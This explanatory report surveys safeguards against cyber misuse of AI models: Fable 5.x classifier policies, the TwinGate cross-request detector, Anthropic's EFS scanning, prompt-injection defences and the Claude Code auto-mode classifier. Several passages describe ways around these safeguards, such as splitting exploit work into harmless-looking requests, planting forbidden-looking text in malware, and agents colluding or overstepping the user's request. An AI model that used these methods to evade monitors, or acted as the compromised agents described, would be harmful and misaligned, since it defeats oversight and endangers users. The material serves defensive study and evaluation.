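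Developers could also use Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released over the summer and whose cyber safeguards trigger less often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on CursorBench 3.2, a test of coding ability, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Opus 5 was probably the better choice for a programmer whose work often touched on security, even before counting the interruptions. A strict classifier can therefore drive away its operator's customers as well as slow users down.

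### When a block helps an attacker

A strict gate can also create problems for defenders that a looser one would largely avoid. For example, an analyst might ask an AI system to take a piece of malware apart. Anthropic classes this as benign work, but the model has to read the malware to do it, and so does any classifier that judges the whole exchange. The malware's author could plant text in the program that resembles a forbidden request. If the gate reacts to that text, it blocks the analyst's work.

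If a fallback is set up, Opus 4.8 can continue the analysis after the flag, though perhaps less well. Anthropic's API blocks the request by default, which ends the analysis. The worst outcome would be in an automated scanning system that treated a missing answer as a clean result, because the planted text would then get the malware past the scan. Such a system should send blocked files to a person or another tool.

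A block can also be evidence that the code under review has a serious flaw, if the gate blocks more often when the model finds one. Suppose that one file in ten has a serious flaw, and that the gate blocks reviews of 60% of the flawed files and 20% of the sound ones. A file whose review is blocked then has a 25% chance of being flawed, up from 10%. An attacker with thousands of files to search could use the blocks to decide where to look first, without seeing the model's findings.

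The size of this leak depends on the gate's rule. Fable 5's original rule tied blocking to how hard a flaw was to find, so a block could reveal something about the code. If the rule instead blocked every search of a given kind, whatever the code contained, those blocks would reveal nothing. Even then, an agent would probably trigger the gate when it moved from finding a flaw to writing an exploit, and the timing of that block would hint that it had found one.

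### Simpler rules in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, replaced the hardest distinction with a simpler one, between source code, which programmers write, and compiled binaries, which computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this version says that anyone may use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The gate still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in binaries. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. Penetration testing and writing exploits also still trigger the fallback.

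A classifier can apply this rule much more easily, because it can usually detect whether the user supplied source code or a binary and doesn't need to estimate how hard the flaws are to find. The rule will still misclassify some users. An attacker can read the source code of any open-source program, and a defender may need to check a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with the new safeguards. The company also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old policy and stopped because Anthropic changed what it permits. For example, if interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 30 of the 60 avoided were for vulnerability searches that the new policy allows, the classifier would have reduced the remaining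 interventions from 70 to 40, or by about 43%.

A separate test supports the claim that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic to Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. The test is better than one built from machine-written prompts because it uses real traffic. However, the language model classified the sessions according to Anthropic's policy, so the test cannot show whether that policy is too strict.

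The improvement did not make the gate noticeably easier to bypass. In an updated version of the automated attack test, with new tasks and eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in single files, which the new policy permits, but obtained no working exploit. The same attacker asked the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on only two.

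Anthropic still kept a wider margin than for Opus 5 because the underlying model had become more dangerous. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5.

### Access for verified defenders

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted professionals models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work. The programme did not include Fable 5 when that model was new, and Anthropic recommended that people with dual-use work apply to use Opus 4.8 with fewer restrictions. A verified penetration tester could therefore do security work, but with a much weaker model than unverified users had for ordinary coding. OpenAI's programme at the time let verified users keep its stronger model.

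In September, Anthropic said that it would soon add Mythos models to the programme, but only a set of US organisations then had access to Mythos 5.1. By the time of Fable 5.2, the next version, security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, as well as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Another approach gives defenders the model's output without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. A customer who can receive only a patch or a security alert is far less able to steer it. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's software and suggests repairs for a person to review, works this way. It has used Mythos 5.1 since September and is available to any customer on Anthropic's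 Enterprise plan.

This arrangement mostly avoids the problem of judging intent, because the product offers no way to ask for an exploit. Some risk remains, because a patch shows where the flaw was, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from patches. A customer who scanned someone else's open-source program could also learn about its flaws before its owners did.

Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This is probably because a better fallback would also be more useful to attackers. Without safeguards, Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, about six times as often as Opus 4.8. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Keeping Opus 4.8 for cyber requests preserves the protection, but users whose harmless requests are flagged lose more capability each time the main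 model improves and the fallback does not.

### Attacks made of permitted requests

Trajectory Labs' testers spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions they divided a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, so there were no grounds to flag them at any threshold. The gate did block requests that stated the real objective.

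Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one only by having a less capable model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results without Fable 5.1's help. This is plausible for well-known vulnerabilities, which other models can also exploit. It is less reassuring about new ones, where the stronger model might provide help that an attacker could not get elsewhere.

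Anthropic had anticipated attacks spread over many requests. From the launch of Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic to models of this class, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect such attacks. Some customers objected to having their data stored, and Anthropic later designed a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure and checks them there. These records matter because the policy allows every request made in the ten sessions. A gate that judged each request by itself could have stopped the testers only by also blocking ordinary defensive work.

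## TwinGate: judging intent across many requests

A gate that judges requests individually has nothing to flag when someone divides a harmful project into harmless requests, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. A gate that reads the whole conversation does better, but users can evade it by opening a new conversation or a second account. TwinGate, a system from April 2026, records every request it receives from all users and looks for requests that could belong to the same harmful project.

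### Divided projects in a single conversation

Even within one conversation, code models often miss a malicious project that is split into smaller tasks. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois team behind *PurpCode*, presents a benchmark of malicious coding requests covering 13 kinds of malware. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,821 plain requests, 5,430 versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques, and 3,601 conversations that split a malicious project into two to five tasks. Each step has a label, from benign to malicious, for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point.

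The team tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, on two sets of 200 prompts. The average refusal rate ranged from 2.5% for StableCode 3B to 54.5% for Amazon's Nova Pro. Models refused divided projects much less often than single requests. The largest drops included 54.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, 45.0 for GPT-4o and 37.5 for Anthropic's Haiku model.

Zhou and colleagues counted any useful help as a failure, even if partial, and did not run the code, so some of these failures would have given an attacker very little. But they also wrote each conversation in advance, whereas a real attacker can change the next request after seeing an answer. Kumar and Maple (2026) found a similar gap in the coding assistant Copilot, which refused nearly all direct requests, but this did not carry over to multi-step development work.

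Training on MoCHA raised refusal rates considerably. The team fine-tuned nine open models on the benchmark's training set, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the models' programming skill. One of the two test sets contained only logic bombs (malicious code that waits for a set date or event), and the training set had none. The table shows the largest model the team trained from each family, before and after fine-tuning.

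| Model | Refusals, kinds of malware in training | Refusals, logic bombs | Coding exercises solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0% → 88.5% | 38.0% → 71.0% | 80.1% → 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 22.5% → 52.0% | 9.0% → 30.5% | 69.3% → 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% → 55.0% | 16.0% → 47.0% | 55.6% → 58.9% |

These refusal rates combine single requests and divided projects, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from the divided ones. The tests also included no harmless conversations that resembled the malicious ones. A backup program, for example, has to go through folders, encrypt files and delete old copies. A model that had learned to treat that combination as malicious would not have scored any lower on these tests.

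In the team's examples, the fine-tuned model helped with the early steps and refused once the conversation became openly malicious. AlquistCoder's team trained its gate on similar sequences. Neither method helps if the user sends each step in a separate conversation.

### How TwinGate connects requests

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the gate cannot link a request to an account, a session or a network address, because an attacker could use several of each. The gate receives a single stream of text, in which the parts of a harmful project may arrive in any order, separated by any number of other people's requests.

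Ordinary text comparison rarely finds these parts, because they have little in common. TwinGate therefore uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers called a vector. If an encoder treats two texts as similar, their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 when the directions are identical and falls as they diverge.

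The first encoder is frozen, meaning that the team used it without further training, and its vectors reflect the plain meaning of a text. The team trained the second encoder to give similar vectors to parts of the same malicious project. For two such parts, i and p, training reduces

−log( exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ / τ) ),

where zᵢ and zₚ are their vectors, the sum runs over all the other requests in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The result is small when the two parts are much more similar to each other than to anything else in the batch. Training therefore pulls the parts together and pushes other requests away from them.

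Training never pulls harmless requests towards each other. The team tried a version that treated harmless and malicious requests alike, and it detected attacks far less well. The training data also included each project's undivided goal. Each part of a project has something in common with that goal, even though two parts may have nothing in common with each other, so including the goal helps the encoder bring the parts together. Detection was substantially worse without the goals. The test data left them out because a real attacker would not send one.

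When a request arrives, the frozen encoder finds the most similar earlier request. If the similarity exceeds a first threshold, the gate treats the new request as a repeat and gives it the same verdict. Otherwise, the trained encoder finds the earlier request most similar by its own measure. The gate blocks the new request if that similarity exceeds a second threshold and passes it if not. It then stores the vectors from both encoders and the verdict.

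Suppose someone asks the first question in a harmful project, and the gate lets it through because it finds no match. The next day, a question arrives that the frozen encoder treats as unrelated but the trained encoder places close to the first, so the gate blocks it. The gate usually cannot catch the first part of a project because it has nothing to compare it with.

The frozen encoder protects harmless users less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, it suppresses false alarms among harmless users who share a topic. But the rule reuses a verdict only for near-repeats, so someone who asks a different question about the same topic still goes through the second comparison. The rule also repeats mistakes, so if the gate wrongly blocks a question, it will block the next person who asks it.

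A single match triggers a block. Requiring two matches reduced the share of malicious projects detected from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%. With the one-match threshold, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker had typically already received one or two answers.

### What the gate caught

The team took 8,681 malicious goals from four public safety benchmarks and used three language models without the usual refusal training to split each goal into separate requests. It kept only the splits whose combined answers were harmful and usable. The same models also split about 250,000 harmless goals, so that the gate could not succeed just by recognising the models' style, as CodeGuard's PromptShield might have done. The rest of the dataset was about 604,000 unrelated harmless requests.

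On goals it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of malicious projects, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer projects at a similar false positive rate. A monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had a fairly competitive detection rate but flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. The monitor's developers built it to follow one user's session, so a stream of requests from many users probably put it at a disadvantage.

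TwinGate's detection rate is measured per project, but its false positive rate is measured per request. The test set had about 870 malicious projects among roughly 360,000 requests. At the reported rates, the gate would catch about 660 of those projects and wrongly block up to about 700 harmless requests. Harmful projects should be much rarer in real traffic, so most blocks would be mistakes. If errors were independent, a harmless coding session of 200 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one block at a false positive rate of 0.2%.

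The rate may well be higher for programmers who work on security. The team removed harmless requests that the source dataset or a version of Llama Guard marked as unsafe, which probably excluded many borderline questions. The malicious goals covered general subjects, not code specifically. In programming, a harmful project often consists of routine tasks that many honest people also request, so malicious requests could be harder for the gate to distinguish from honest ones.

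Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against CKA-Agent, an automated attacker that divides a harmful goal into parts and tries other parts when one is blocked. Its attack success rate was about 99% without TwinGate and 9% with it. The failed attempts helped TwinGate, which stored each one and could match later requests against it. Rewording every request raised the success rate to about 16%, and an attacker with a copy of the trained encoder's weights reached 18%. Surrounding the harmful requests with harmless text gave a success rate of no more than 10%.

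These results may be optimistic, because CKA-Agent also produced the malicious training data. When the team left one of the three dividing models out of training, detection of that model's attacks fell only slightly. But the omitted model used the same method as the others, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

An attacker could also try to fill the memory with requests that make the gate block honest users. Even when the team gave this attacker the gate's weights and the exact harmless requests that would follow, the false positive rate stayed near 0.2%.

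The paper also derives a limit on how many parts an attacker can get past the gate. The vectors of any two undetected parts must be at least an angle r apart, which the second threshold determines. If all useful parts lie within an angle R of the goal, the number that fit is at most

(2R / r)^d,

where d is the number of dimensions in which the parts can vary. This limit could be too high to matter. If 2R/r is 2 and d is 10, it allows 1,024 parts, far more than most projects need. Sun and colleagues add that each further part takes exponentially more attempts to find. But if every earlier part ruled out half of the possible wordings, the fifth would take only about 16 attempts, which is little work for an automated attacker.

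### The size of the memory

TwinGate is fast because each encoder has only about 400 million parameters and reads a request once. On four data-centre graphics processors, the system handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for the larger classifiers. It returned 99% of its verdicts within 300 milliseconds. The code generator can start processing a request while TwinGate checks it, so users may not notice any delay.

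Storage is a bigger constraint. One of these processors can hold about 6 million records, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, and an attacker could wait longer than that between requests. TwinGate therefore merges similar records when its memory is full. In the team's test, the gate kept most of its accuracy with a quarter as many records as requests, but accuracy declined noticeably when records were cut to 15% of requests. Even with a quarter, 30 days of traffic at that rate would fill 108 processors, so an operator would probably need to use cheaper storage or keep records for less time.

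A larger memory also makes false matches more likely. The accuracy test involved roughly 360,000 requests, and the team's tests with millions of records measured only speed. If each stored request had the same small chance of matching a harmless one by accident, a memory of 6 million would raise the false positive rate from 0.2% to about 3%. Reusing verdicts for repeats would prevent some of these errors. The operator could also raise the second threshold, but TwinGate would then miss more projects.

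### Keeping the records with the customer

Anthropic also looks for misuse spread over many requests but, unlike TwinGate, does not assume that the sender is unknown. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of attacks that Anthropic could detect in the 30 days of Fable 5 records. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work, while espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. By default, no employee could read the records, but a small group of approved reviewers could examine flagged material.

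Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's alternative for customers who objected, entered public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the customer must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) adds that the records can include the model's reasoning.

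The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what the scans look for, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes an operation of this kind that Anthropic reported in September. The attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations, divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

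When a scan finds something suspicious, it creates a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not the prompts or answers. The customer receives the alert and decides how to respond. Metz reports that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot access the related data.

It is less clear how much the customer's own staff can see. Abdullahi says the customer's security team reviews the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. But according to Exame, Anthropic's documentation describes a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. The team may look up the conversations in the customer's own logs, in which case the review's quality would depend on what the customer has logged.

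EFS raises alerts but does not block requests, so the model may have finished the work before anyone reads the alert. Fable's other classifiers still check exchanges as they happen. EFS covers only requests through Anthropic's Messages API, which developers use to send prompts and receive answers. It does not automatically cover data that other features store, such as uploaded files or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

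Leaving the response to the customer makes sense when the culprit is an outsider with a stolen password or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert may go to the people responsible while Anthropic cannot read the evidence. Each scan presumably covers one customer's records, so a project split between accounts at two companies would probably go undetected. TwinGate could still connect the parts of the project if both companies' requests passed through the same gate.

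Neither Anthropic's announcement nor these press reports give a detection rate, a false positive rate or the usual delay before an alert. Without these figures, readers cannot tell how many divided projects the scans find that the ordinary classifiers miss, or how many false alarms a customer's security team has to investigate.

OpenAI is working on the same problem. Its existing safeguards for customers eligible for zero data retention judge each interaction separately. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions while keeping the company's promise not to retain these customers' data.

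### What the memory costs honest users

A gate with memory has to keep information that other gates could discard. TwinGate stores vectors and verdicts, and does not need names or the original text. But the vectors are useful only because they preserve much of a request's meaning, so an operator should treat them as sensitive. EFS reveals far more because it keeps the full text, but the customer controls where that text is stored and who has the keys.

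TwinGate's comparisons across users can also be unfair. Suppose a criminal asks how programs record keystrokes, and a developer of accessibility software later asks a related question. TwinGate may block the developer because of the criminal's request. The developer would have no way of knowing this, and the operator could hardly explain the block without revealing something about another user's request. Comparing requests only within one account or company would avoid this problem, but an attacker could then evade detection by using several accounts.

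A match between two strangers' requests is weak evidence against either person, so blocking seems too severe. An operator could instead send the exchange to a slower classifier or fall back to a weaker model. Sun and colleagues tested only blocking, so it is unknown how much protection these milder responses would preserve.

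## A semantic gate for coding agents that read third-party content

Most of the gates described so far are designed to detect harmful users. But a coding agent also reads material that its user didn't write, such as files, web pages, comments on bug reports and tool descriptions. An attacker may have planted instructions in that material, which is known as prompt injection. For example, an honest programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug, not knowing that an attacker has left a comment on the bug report instructing the agent to upload the project's passwords. A classifier that reads only the programmer's request would miss the attack, because the request itself is harmless.

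The user's request can usually be trusted, so the gate has to check whether everything else the agent reads or does is consistent with it. Designers can screen or rewrite third-party content before the agent reads it, or check the agent's actions afterwards.

### Screening tool descriptions before the agent writes code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools such as databases and search services. The model usually calls one tool, reads the result, then decides what to call next. With code execution, the model writes a single program that calls all the tools it needs and runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. A February 2026 study found that code execution took less time and used fewer tokens, with similar results on most tasks. However, planted text could shape a whole program before the model received any intermediate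 results.

The study proposed a semantic gate, which judges what a text means instead of searching it for known patterns. The gate operates after the agent has found its tools but before it writes any code:

1. The agent collects the names, folder structure and descriptions of the available tools.
2. A separate language model receives this material along with the user's original query.
3. This model judges whether the material contains instructions, when it should only describe the tools.
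4. If it does, the system halts and warns the user. Otherwise, the agent writes its program.

A second gate checks the program's results and error messages before the agent reads them, and blocks any that contain instructions or do not fit the user's request. The design also includes conventional code inspection, a sandbox and limits on what the program can use while it runs.

The researchers altered a database server and used it to test four attacks on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the first, a planted instruction reversed the condition in a query, so a request for the people with access to one door returned those with access to other doors. In the second, a tool's description sent the agent into an endless loop. In the third, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey, and the agent listed that person's doors. In the fourth, an error message led the agent to create an administrator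 account. A sandbox alone could not prevent these attacks, because they used only actions that it allowed.

The complete set of defences blocked all four attacks in every trial. This result is weak evidence for the semantic gate, because it measures all the defences together and the researchers did not test attackers who knew about them. One planted file even had a name describing its contents as important instructions.

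The study doesn't report a false positive rate either, and false alarms could be common because legitimate tool descriptions often contain instructions. The description that caused the endless loop included an instruction to refresh the session after connecting, which could be sensible advice for another tool. If the gate halted at every such instruction, users would soon dismiss its warnings.

The wrong-passkey attack shows another limit because it contained no instruction. The agent answered with a plausible list of doors, and it is unclear how a judge could have detected the error without looking up the passkey.

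### Rewriting what the agent reads

In the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, one model can use tools but never reads untrusted content directly. A second, quarantined model reads the content and summarises it for the first, but has no tools. This design does not depend on deciding whether content is hostile. Planted text may mislead the quarantined model, but that model cannot act on it. The remaining danger is that its summary will mislead the first model.

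In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a version that passes the output of every tool through the quarantined model. The model is instructed to describe any commands in neutral language, copy only plain facts such as file names and numbers, and add a warning if the content looks suspicious. The team compared this with two monitors that score the agents' messages and actions and block suspicious ones. One judges each action alone, and the other also reads the agent's history.

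The first three columns below show attack success rates. In the first, a user asks for malware. In the second, one agent in a team has secret orders to insert a vulnerability while fixing a bug. In the third, two agents each insert half of a vulnerability. The last column shows the share of bugs that the agents fixed without an attack.

| Defence | Malware request | Compromised agent | Colluding agents | Bugs fixed |
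|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 8.8% | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |
| Monitor, single actions | 0% | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Monitor with history | 0% | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |

None of these experiments tested prompt injection, the attack the dual-LLM pattern is designed to stop. The pattern's weak results on malware and compromised agents are unsurprising, because the harmful goal in those tests came from the user or from the agent's own instructions, and summarising tool output does not remove a goal that comes from either source.

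The drop in performance is more informative, because it would be much the same whatever the attack. With the dual-LLM pattern, the share of bugs the agents fixed fell by about 9 percentage points, which is too much to be explained by chance. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to the summaries, which leave out information the agent needs. The drop is probably larger in programming than in many other tasks, since a paraphrase of an error message or a line of code is a poor substitute for the exact text. Users would also get this weaker performance on every task, even when no one had planted malicious content.

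The single-action monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried other approaches and fixed about as many bugs as before. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the wrongful blocks from 27 to 3 but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

Neither monitor measurably reduced collusion. Each agent's change was harmless by itself, much like the requests of a malicious user who divides up a project. Reading the history did not help, perhaps because the monitor kept a separate history for each agent and so never compared the two agents' changes.

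### A poor judge and a missing sequence

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that no model should decide what a coding agent is allowed to do. They tested the model Qwen3 4B as a gatekeeper on 252 proposed actions. It blocked all 132 attacks but also 118 of the 120 harmless actions, a false positive rate of 98.3%, which is only slightly better than blocking everything.

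This result is weak evidence about larger judges. The team gave the model a bare instruction to answer "block" or "allow", and they describe the result as a worst case for small models. They expect a leading model to wrongly block far fewer actions.

The second experiment avoided relying on a weak judge by using an idealised policy. The policy listed the tools, programs, folders and websites that the user's work required, and checked each action separately against this list without error. It let through all 12 harmless workflows but missed 4 of 12 five-step attacks. In one of the four, the policy allowed an agent to read a secret and write an encoded copy into a notes file, then allowed a second agent to read the notes and send the contents to an approved website.

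In another missed attack, an agent read a hostile bug report and then ran an approved program for the attacker's purposes. The other two used a malicious archive and a disguised executable file. A check on a single action could have caught either one by inspecting the file, which this policy did not do. At most two of the four misses therefore depended on the order of events, so the experiment makes judging actions one at a time look somewhat weaker than it is.

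### Fixed permissions beneath the models

The case for fixed permissions starts from the fact that an agent can usually read whatever its user can read and connect to whatever its user can reach. If the agent follows an instruction in a planted comment, whoever planted it effectively gains the same access. A better judge makes this less likely, but Hegelich and colleagues argue that a judge that is right only on average cannot guarantee a limit.

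Their alternative puts ordinary software beneath the models to check every file, program and network connection the agent tries to use. These checks apply to the actual file path or network address and not to anyone's description of the action, so rewording an instruction does not change the outcome. An agent starts with no permissions beyond those it has been granted. If it delegates work to another agent, the second agent's permissions must be a subset of its own:

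Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent).

To catch attacks spread over several steps, the software also labels every agent and file. A label has two parts, which record how trustworthy the source is and whether the content is sensitive. When an agent reads a file, its label becomes

label(agent) ⊔ label(file),

where ⊔ takes the worse value of each part. A file that the agent writes inherits the agent's label in the same way. In the example of the notes file, the first agent becomes sensitive when it reads the secret. The notes become sensitive when that agent writes them, and the second agent becomes sensitive when it reads them. Sensitive agents may not use the network, so the software refuses the upload without having to recognise the encoded secret.

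A simpler rule blocked edits, programs and network access once an agent had read anything from outside. It stopped all 12 attacks but also 10 of the 12 harmless workflows. Most of those workflows began with someone else's bug report or comment. The two-part labels stopped all 12 attacks and none of the harmless workflows. They allow an agent that has summarised an outside report to edit files and run isolated tests, but not to use the network or run arbitrary commands.

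On the 252 single actions, the fixed checks blocked 124 of the 132 attacks and none of the 120 harmless actions. The team then added five rules and blocked every attack, but testing the rules on the attacks that prompted them is weak evidence of how they would handle new ones. The same people also designed both the system and the tests. Even setting that aside, zero false alarms in 120 actions is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, which would cause frequent interruptions over a long session. The speed advantage is clearer, with a typical check taking about 32 microseconds, compared with 142 milliseconds for the small judge.

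Fixed permissions also cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones among the actions they allow, so this part of the problem still requires judgement. An agent needs permission to edit the project's files, and the same permission lets it follow a planted instruction to weaken a password check. Hegelich and colleagues add separate code checks and a reviewing model to catch such changes, but acknowledge that finding unfamiliar flaws depends on the reviewing model's ability.

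Somebody also has to set the permissions, and users tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created rules that automatically approved some shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

### What Claude Code's classifier may read

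Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

Some fixed rules still apply before the classifier runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends any user approval rule broad enough to let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

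In the original design, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes all of the agent's explanations and tool outputs.

The classifier does not see the agent's explanations, because they could mislead it. For example, an agent might claim that the user had already approved a deletion. The classifier also does not see tool output, because planted instructions arrive there. A file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never reads that file, but it can still block the action because it sees that the agent is about to send passwords to a site the user did not mention.

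This leaves the classifier without some useful information. If the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepted this loss after testing the alternatives. The classifier became worse at judging actions that went beyond the user's request when it also read the explanations and tool output. Reading only the actions let the fewest dangerous ones through, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

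Anthropic's classifiers for questions about weapons, by contrast, improved when they read the request and answer together. More context helps when it shows what the user wants, but it can do harm when it comes from the agent under review or a third party, because either may give a misleading reason for the action.

Anthropic later gave the classifier a little more information in response to tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier could now check whether code was going to a public or private destination, and whether a command might destroy unsaved changes. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These additions are mostly simple facts about the project, which leave less room for persuasion than an agent's explanation does.

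### How well auto mode works

Like the gates around Fable 5 and Codex, the classifier has two stages. The quick first stage is instructed to block when uncertain, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
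| Data leaks missed, 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% false positive rate shows how unrepresentative the small judge's 98.3% was, although the two tests used different actions. The agent receives the reason for each block and can look for a safer approach, so a false alarm rarely ends a session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system asks the user to take over.

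The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases in which the agent, while working on a user's task, went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user's intent can therefore be hard to judge even when nobody is trying to disguise it.

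In a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on code and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected about 5%. The study probably exaggerates how careless people are, because the testers were working in an artificial environment and had less to lose than they would with their own code. But the decline over a session suggests that frequent approval requests make people less attentive.

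When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent treats the instruction as if it came from the user. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. The classifier runs again when the second agent finishes, in case something the agent read has misled it.

A separate detector scans tool output for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If it finds one, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue, whereas the MCP study's gate halts. A false alarm causes little disruption, but the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning and on the classifier catching any harmful action that follows.

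Trajectory Labs, the security company that also tested Fable 5's safeguards, measured resistance to prompt injection for Anthropic. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode, so the test could measure very little benefit from the extra checks. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time under Codex's Auto-review mode. This is better evidence that checking actions can reduce successful prompt injections, at least when the agent itself is easier to mislead.

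Anthropic does not present the classifier as a replacement for fixed limits. When Anthropic launched the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments, where any action the classifier wrongly allows can reach only the files and networks available there.
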